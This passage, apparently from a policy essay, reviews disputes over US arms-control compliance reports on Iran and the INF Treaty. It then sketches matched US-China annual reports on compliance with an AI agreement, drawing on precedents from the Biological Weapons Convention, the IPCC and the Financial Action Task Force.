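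The 2019 edition caused an open dispute. In April the State Department posted a shortened version on its website, removed it and posted it again, according to Israel Hayom's *Sources* (2019). Five people with knowledge of the dispute told Reuters that intelligence agencies and some State Department officials feared that it slanted assessments of Iran (*Dispute flares among U.S. officials over Trump administration Iran arms control report*). After the full version came out in August, *Sources say Pompeo Aides 'Softened' Iran Report Despite Signals Intelligence* (Rosen, 2019) reported the opposite complaint, that officials had weakened the passages on Iran and left out intercepted communications. Both complaints came from unnamed people inside the government. They do not establish which way the text was wrong, but they show that officials thought the wording mattered enough to fight over.

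Cautious reports can also mislead readers. From 2010 to 2013 the State Department declared that nobody had raised new issues under the INF Treaty. This was literally true, because the department did not raise the 9M729 missile with Moscow until May 2013. So the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the 2013 Arms Control Compliance Report* (2013) found no obvious basis in that report for the claim by some members of Congress that Russia was in active non-compliance. A year later the State Department announced that Russia had violated the treaty.

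### A sketch of matched reports on AI

Washington and Beijing could each publish a yearly report on both countries' compliance with an AI agreement. This section only sketches the proposal, though most of its parts have precedents.

Both governments would fill in the same template, in which each would have to mark every article of the agreement "no concern", "concern", "violation" or "withheld", and give the date it first raised any problem with the other side. Such a template would have exposed the careful wording about the INF Treaty. Brazil would learn from a "withheld" entry that a secret finding might exist. The entry would also alert the accused government, so governments would probably use "withheld" for many articles at once.

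Standard reporting forms already exist for biological research and for European armed forces. More than 110 of the 186 members of the Biological Weapons Convention submitted reports for 2024, according to the State Department. Russia has regularly declared "nothing new" about its biodefence work, and it has not supplied its annual Vienna Document figures on its armed forces since December 2021. A standard form makes omissions obvious but cannot ensure that states answer honestly.

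Agreed confidence terms would be more novel between rivals. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries American and Chinese officials have both approved, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. If each government had to use such a scale, outsiders could eventually test its record. Six or seven errors among 20 "likely" findings need not discredit the author, but two errors among three "very likely" findings would look bad. Collecting that many cases could take a long time, since the evidence that settled the charges of 1984 took between four and eight years to arrive.

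The reports would also need figures that others could examine. New START's published totals are a precedent for routine data such as the number of declared chips and the size of the largest training run. The useful details in an accusation would be a place and a time, which Yeaw supplied about Lop Nur. If the United States named a suspected data centre in Inner Mongolia, Indonesia could buy its own satellite images and check whether cooling equipment had appeared on the stated date. But the United States might refuse to name a site it knew about only from an informant.

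Each government would see the other's draft, perhaps 30 days before publication, and have its reply printed in the same document. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly lets an inspected state attach written comments to the inspectors' final report. China could use its reply to raise an unrelated complaint, but readers would see the unanswered charge directly above it.

Outside review has a good precedent in finance. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, has experts from other countries or international organisations assess each member. They grade it from "compliant" to "non-compliant" on a common list of standards, consider its comments and publish the result. Both the United States and China have been assessed this way. Reviewers of AI reports could judge whether the published evidence supported the grade, and whether a concern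 from the previous year had disappeared without explanation. They could not judge secret evidence unless the accuser shared it, as several governments did with the IAEA over Iran. Neither power has much reason to let foreigners grade its intelligence work, so they would probably drop outside review first.

Even candid reports would reassure third states more about one power than the other. In the earlier example, where A has the better intelligence and each power announces half of the violations it detects, a third state that heard of no violations for a year would put the probability of cheating at 13.0% for B and 17.5% for A. If compulsory reports raised the announced share to nine-tenths, the probability would fall to 6.5% for B but only to 15.4% for A, because B cannot report violations it does not detect.
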